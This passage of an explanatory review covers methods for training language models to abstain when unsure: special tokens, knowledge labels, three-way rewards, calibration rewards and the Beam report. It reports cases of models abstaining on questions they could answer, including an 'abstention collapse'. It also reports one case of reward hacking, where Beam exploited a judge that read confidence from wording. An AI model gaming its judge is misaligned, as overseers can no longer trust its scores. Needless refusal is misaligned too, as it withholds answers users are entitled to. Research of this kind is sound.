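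λ = ½ × (1 − P(right token) / P(most likely token)).

Suppose the text reads "Orla Venstrand plays the hurdy-gurdy", and the model gives "violin" a probability of 40% and "hurdy" 4%. Then λ = ½ × (1 − 0.04/0.40) = 0.45, so the target becomes 55% "hurdy" and 45% "I don't know". Because of the factor of ½, the target never gives "I don't know" a higher probability than the correct token. When the model's top choice is correct, a penalty lowers the probability of "I don't know". A version without these two safeguards learned to predict "I don't know" almost everywhere.

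The method worked well on Mistral 7B, a base model. On TriviaQA questions reworded as sentences to complete, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 52.0% to 72.5%. It still got 52.0% of all questions right, so it guessed less without losing right answers. On PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but right answers fell from 35.5% to 20.5% of all questions.

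Much of this is possible without training. Cohen and colleagues also sampled several answers from the original model and accepted an answer only if most of the samples meant the same thing. This method gave about as many right answers on both tests, and its accuracy on attempted questions was 68.5% and 68.7%. However, it needs several samples per question, while training the token took a billion tokens of text.

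The main drawback is that an unpredictable next word doesn't always mean a missing fact. After "The concert was", a model may predict "sold" while the text continues with "wonderful". The training treats this mismatch like a missing fact, such as Venstrand's instrument, and the new token becomes likely in all kinds of text. Cohen and colleagues had to make the model ignore the token when writing summaries.

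*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar token during fine-tuning, which needs much less text. But the model still decides token by token, so one doubtful word can turn a whole answer into an abstention.

### More skill or more caution?

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tested several of these methods on the same base model and data, which allows a fairer comparison. The table below follows from its reported rates on HaluEval and treats every marked answer as an abstention:

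| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Special token, as in Huang and colleagues | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning | 26% | 31% | 43% |
| R-Tuning | 15% | 7% | 78% |

Each method in the table is more cautious than the one above it, giving fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, R-Tuning scores best here, even though it marks half of its right answers as unsure. Under the same rule, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning scores best on the science questions, where the model knew more.

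*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) rightly concludes from this kind of problem that a fair comparison has to hold the answer rate fixed. Adjusting a system's confidence threshold changes how many questions it answers, so testers can plot a curve of errors against answers given. A model trained to abstain supplies only one point, which testers should compare with the curve at the same answer rate. Few of the results above include such a comparison.

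Results from different papers are even harder to compare, because the methods disagree about what a model knows:

| Method | When a fact counts as known | Results on new subjects or kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| CRaFT | Enough of ten sampled answers are right | On search queries, Llama 3 did worse by Zhu and colleagues' score than with a prompt alone (0.4 against 5.0) |
| Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning | At least one of five sampled answers is right | On one test it marked 42% of answers to answerable questions but only 16% of those to unanswerable ones |
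| GeoDe | The classifier puts the question on the known side | Qwen declined 94.5% of questions about synthetic entities, against 78.2% with R-Tuning |
| Recall Rewrite | The model supports the claim under several questions | It declined 66% of questions about invented concepts, against 44% with ordinary data, but more of its refusals were unwarranted (29% against 21%) |
| Special token | The right next token is the most likely one | Accuracy on attempted questions rose on all five factual test sets |

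If a model gets a fact right 30% of the time but its most likely answer is wrong, R-Tuning's single test would probably label the fact "I don't know". Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning would do so only if all five samples were wrong, a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

CRaFT and GeoDe start from chat models, while the other three experiments start from base models, which rarely abstain. None of the five starts with a chat model that abstains too much and tries to correct it. They show how to add abstention with less damage, but not how to get a model to stop denying what it knows about Venstrand.

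### Labels go out of date

Each label records what one version of a model could do when it was tested. If a developer labels a question about Venstrand's instrument "I don't know", later fine-tunes the model on her biography, and then reuses the old abstention data, the label trains the model to say it doesn't know a fact it has just learned. CRaFT wouldn't detect this, because its trial run uses only questions that the model already answers well. GeoDe's answering score wouldn't include the new knowledge either, because it counts only right answers to questions that the original model got right.

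Labels can also become outdated if learning new facts makes the model forget an old one. An example that still gives the forgotten fact as the answer then trains the model to state something it can't reliably recall.

Retesting the model after it learns the biography helps only if the test can elicit the new facts. If the model can complete a sentence about the hurdy-gurdy but fails the chat question, a retest that uses only questions would label the fact unknown, and the next round of training would teach the model to abstain. Training on the correct answer is probably better, because it gives the model practice in retrieving a fact it already has.

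In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented future events, such as a typhoon in Japan in the 2030s, and wrote new labels along with the new facts. Across several methods that put relevant facts in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 72.5% of the time even when the facts were there, and its accuracy averaged 17.1%.

They therefore trained models on synthetic news articles about the events, then on pairs of replies to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For a taught fact, the preferred reply reaches the right answer through reasoning, and the rejected one may be an outdated answer, a made-up answer or an unwanted abstention. For a question about an entity the model hasn't learned about, or an overly specific question about one it has, the preferred reply is an abstention and the rejected one is a guess.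 Accuracy on questions about the events was about 14 points higher than with earlier methods.

For Venstrand, these pairs would favour "the hurdy-gurdy" over "I don't know", but "I don't know" over an invented shoe size or a guess about another musician. They train the model both to use the new fact and to abstain on questions it still can't answer, which none of the five labelling methods is designed to do. But the developer has to know which facts are new to the model and which it still lacks. That is easy for an invented musician but much harder for a large collection of real documents, some of which the model has already partly learned. Methods that reward the model based on its current answers don't need fixed labels, but they do need a way to check those answers.

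## Can reinforcement learning teach a model when to answer?

Reinforcement learning scores a model's current replies, so it doesn't depend on labels that record what the model used to know. The simplest reward that allows abstention gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 50%, used for training instead of testing.

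A larger penalty raises the threshold, which is λ/(1 + λ) if a wrong answer loses λ points. A reward for abstaining also raises it. If abstaining earns half a point and a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold is 75%.

### Comparing replies in a group

Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several replies to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

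advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model has learned Orla Venstrand's biography. In eight replies about her instrument, it says "the hurdy-gurdy" twice and "I don't know" six times. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the abstentions get −0.58. Training then makes the model answer more often.

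Suppose the model is then asked about an invented musician with no biography, and it answers "the violin" twice and abstains six times. The abstentions get an advantage of +0.58 and the guesses −1.73. The same reward therefore discourages unwarranted abstention in the first case and guessing in the second, without anyone having to label which musicians the model knows. But if all eight replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

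### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used this three-way reward with GRPO on two open chat models. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared the result with several other methods. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG test questions, without any documents in the prompt:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
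| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by 28 points and right answers by only 1.4 points. It also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning, so it did more than make the model cautious. Right answers fell more for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, from 30.6% to 24.9%, while its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%. When the prompt included retrieved documents, Llama's right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

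The TruthRL model's abstention behaviour also transferred sensibly to school maths problems. The original model could solve 83.0% of them. The TruthRL model solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%, whereas the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3%.

Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. With documents in the prompt, Llama's results on CRAG were:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
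|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as expected from the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they measure success by right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0 points. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model in the last row would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

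They also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the original model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. This lowered the average score across four test sets from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to these labels, which record what the model knew before training and don't change as it learns.

### Ordinary rewards remove abstention

The right-or-wrong reward in the first table eliminated abstention because "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same problem in maths training. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

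To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which another model wrote by deleting a condition or making it vague. Abstaining on these earned 1 point. Qwen then abstained on 85% of the word problems, but its accuracy on some solvable problems was lower than with ordinary training (85% against 90% on school maths, and 50% against 57% on a harder competition).

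The model also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the factual test included no answerable questions, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. On solvable problems, abstaining and answering wrongly both earned 0, so the reward still favoured guessing whenever a question had an answer. The training taught the model to recognise flawed questions, which is different from recognising that it doesn't know a fact, such as what a particular musician plays.

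Two later methods also focus on missing information. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain on unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Abstaining alone earned 0.3 points, and a correct explanation earned another 0.7. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while abstention on answerable ones rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. When Liang and colleagues removed the 1-point penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, abstention on those questions rose to 36.2%.

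Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained a model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself whose prompt allowed it to abstain, with no reward for correct answers. The only training example was a problem about the cost of a payphone call that left out the initial rate. After ten updates, Qwen3-4B handled 86.1% of unanswerable questions correctly, up from 47.0%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored brought no improvement.

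Li and Gu explain that the model's reasoning often identified missing information, but the model then invented a value. Their training made the model act on what it had identified. A question about Venstrand's instrument has no missing premise to identify.

### How penalties can silence a model

A reward that penalizes errors can also make a model abstain on nearly everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call this a collapse. The simplest version follows from the group formula: if every sampled reply abstains, all rewards are 0 and the model gets no signal to start answering again. Their derivation shows how the model gets there, and why the usual safeguard doesn't stop it:

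1. Let the model answer a question with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The number v is a learned score, and a higher v means that the model answers more often.
2. If its answer is right with probability q, answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is s × m.
3. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of this reward, which is s(1 − s)m. If the model answers only once in 1,000 attempts, the slope is about a thousandth of m, even when answering would pay well.
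4. Developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, whose score was v₀. With a penalty of strength β, the total push on v is s(1 − s)[m − β(v − v₀)]. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both terms, so the pull back towards the original model vanishes along with the reward signal.
5. If every question had its own v, the model would still settle close to the right choice on each one. But a network uses much of the same machinery for all questions, so errors on hard questions can also lower v on easy ones.

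Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only if it is more than about 82% likely to be right. The model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, for an overall average loss of about 1.5. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, but the training effect shared across questions pushes the model to abstain on all of them. As it abstains more, its average reward rises from about −1.5 to 0, so a developer who watches only the reward would think training was going well.

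GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the size of the penalty. If seven of eight replies abstain and the other is a wrong answer, that answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A right answer in its place would get +2.65, so when answers are this rare, the model is in effect training with a threshold of 50%, whatever threshold the developer chose. Discarding groups in which every reply abstains doesn't prevent the collapse either. Each update becomes more informative but requires more samples, so the reward's expected effect per sampled reply is unchanged.

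Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, using a training mix on which a model would lose points by answering everything. They restricted the first token of each reply to either answering or abstaining. On 500 test questions that Qwen2.5 1.5B could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so almost all of these abstentions were unwarranted.

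A control run excluded the rewards from hard questions but was otherwise identical. The median probability of answering stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also nearly stopped answering within ten steps. It started answering again after about 6,000 steps.

TruthRL avoided this outcome with a similar reward. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty was only 1 point and that its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining, especially with documents in the prompt. This may not fully explain the result, because without documents, the Llama model that answered every CRAG question got 57% wrong, yet the TruthRL model still answered 55% of the questions. The collapse experiments used small models, a mixture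 chosen to meet the theory's conditions and a forced choice at the first token, so they don't show how often ordinary chat training would cause a collapse.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can avoid the choice between answering and abstaining if it always answers and also states how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Its reward is

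correctness − (confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers "the hurdy-gurdy" and has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

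The model gets the highest reward on average by reporting its actual confidence. The top and bottom rows reproduce the three-way reward, since 0% confidence scores the same as abstaining and 100% scores the same as a plain answer. RLCR adds the confidence levels in between, so the model can answer that Venstrand probably plays the hurdy-gurdy. A user or a program can decide later how much confidence is enough.

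A model that states its true probability p of being right earns p² on average. This average is never negative, and it grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate point for correctness, the model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence:

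| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other test sets | Calibration error on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model in the second row to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

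A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. AUROC is a better measure here because it shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It was 0.69 for RLCR and 0.50, no better than chance, for the right-or-wrong reward. A developer who hid RLCR's low-confidence answers would therefore also hide many correct ones.

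Che and colleagues propose much the same method to fix the collapse. The model answers every question during training and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold only when people use the model. Because the model never abstains in training, it can't lose its training signal by abstaining on every question.

They give correctness twice the weight that RLCR does because RLCR gives little reward for improving accuracy, especially on hard questions. Improving from a 10% to a 20% chance of being right raises the average reward by only 0.03 under RLCR, but by 0.13 with the extra weight.

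In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions the model was confident enough to answer from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, these figures reached 98% and 94%. However, Che and colleagues used a simple classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so these results don't show that the model could state its confidence in words.

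### Knowledge calibration in Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used a three-way reward in a full-scale chat model. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and questions for "knowledge calibration" made up about 3% of the tasks in this part of its reinforcement learning. The training had four parts:

1. **Write the questions.** Reflection generated short factual questions from web documents in Beam's pretraining data, such as which Texas newspaperman supposedly invented "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). It removed questions that were ambiguous, depended on the date or had a false premise.
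2. **Introduce abstention.** The model rarely abstained at first, and reinforcement learning can't reward a reply that never appears. Reflection therefore fine-tuned it on examples from an earlier version of Beam, about two-thirds of them abstentions and the rest correct answers.
3. **Choose useful questions.** The model answered each question 16 times. Reflection dropped the questions on which every reply earned the same reward and drew equally from five levels of average reward.
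4. **Score the replies.** A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. This sets the threshold at 50%, just as rewards of 1, 0 and −1 do.

The third part probably also helps to prevent a collapse, because answering is less likely to lose reward on average when the mixture includes plenty of questions the model can answer.

Reflection first tried five levels of reward, ranked as in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, with a hedged right answer above an abstention and a hedged wrong answer below it. But the judge inferred confidence from the wording of a reply, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection then counted every hedged answer as an abstention, so a reply like "I think it's the hurdy-gurdy" earned 0.5 whether or not it was right.

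This closes the loophole but doesn't reward the model for making its hedged answers accurate. A hedged guess about an unfamiliar musician gets the same reward as "I don't know". RLCR avoids this problem by asking the model to state its confidence as a number, which a program can score without interpreting the wording.

Reflection reports that the model made fewer confident errors as training progressed, while its accuracy stayed roughly stable on questions it knew beforehand. It describes the result as a drop in wrong answers without a rise in right ones, and the training added no new facts. Before this training, longer reasoning also tended to turn abstentions into errors. Of the questions on which the model abstained after brief reasoning, it answered 41% incorrectly after longer reasoning. After the training, that share was 12%.

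The finished Beam scored 10.8 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Four other open models in the comparison scored between 6.6 and 22.6, so Beam's result was unremarkable. The score also reflects how many facts a model knows, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration training.

### Applying these rewards to a newly taught fact

None of these experiments taught a model new facts and then used reinforcement learning to adjust when it answered. A developer could try this by writing questions from the new documents, as Reflection did with its pretraining data. If "the hurdy-gurdy" already appears in some replies from Venstrand's model, a three-way reward should make that answer more common. The mixture would also need questions about musicians without biographies, so that the model loses points for guessing about them.

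Like labels based on chat questions, reinforcement learning could make the model abstain more on a fact that it has stored but can't retrieve in chat, because its sampled replies would contain only abstentions and wrong guesses. The developer would first have to get the model to give the right answer at least occasionally, for example by training it on some questions and answers about the new facts. Similarly, Reflection had to introduce abstentions before it could reward them.
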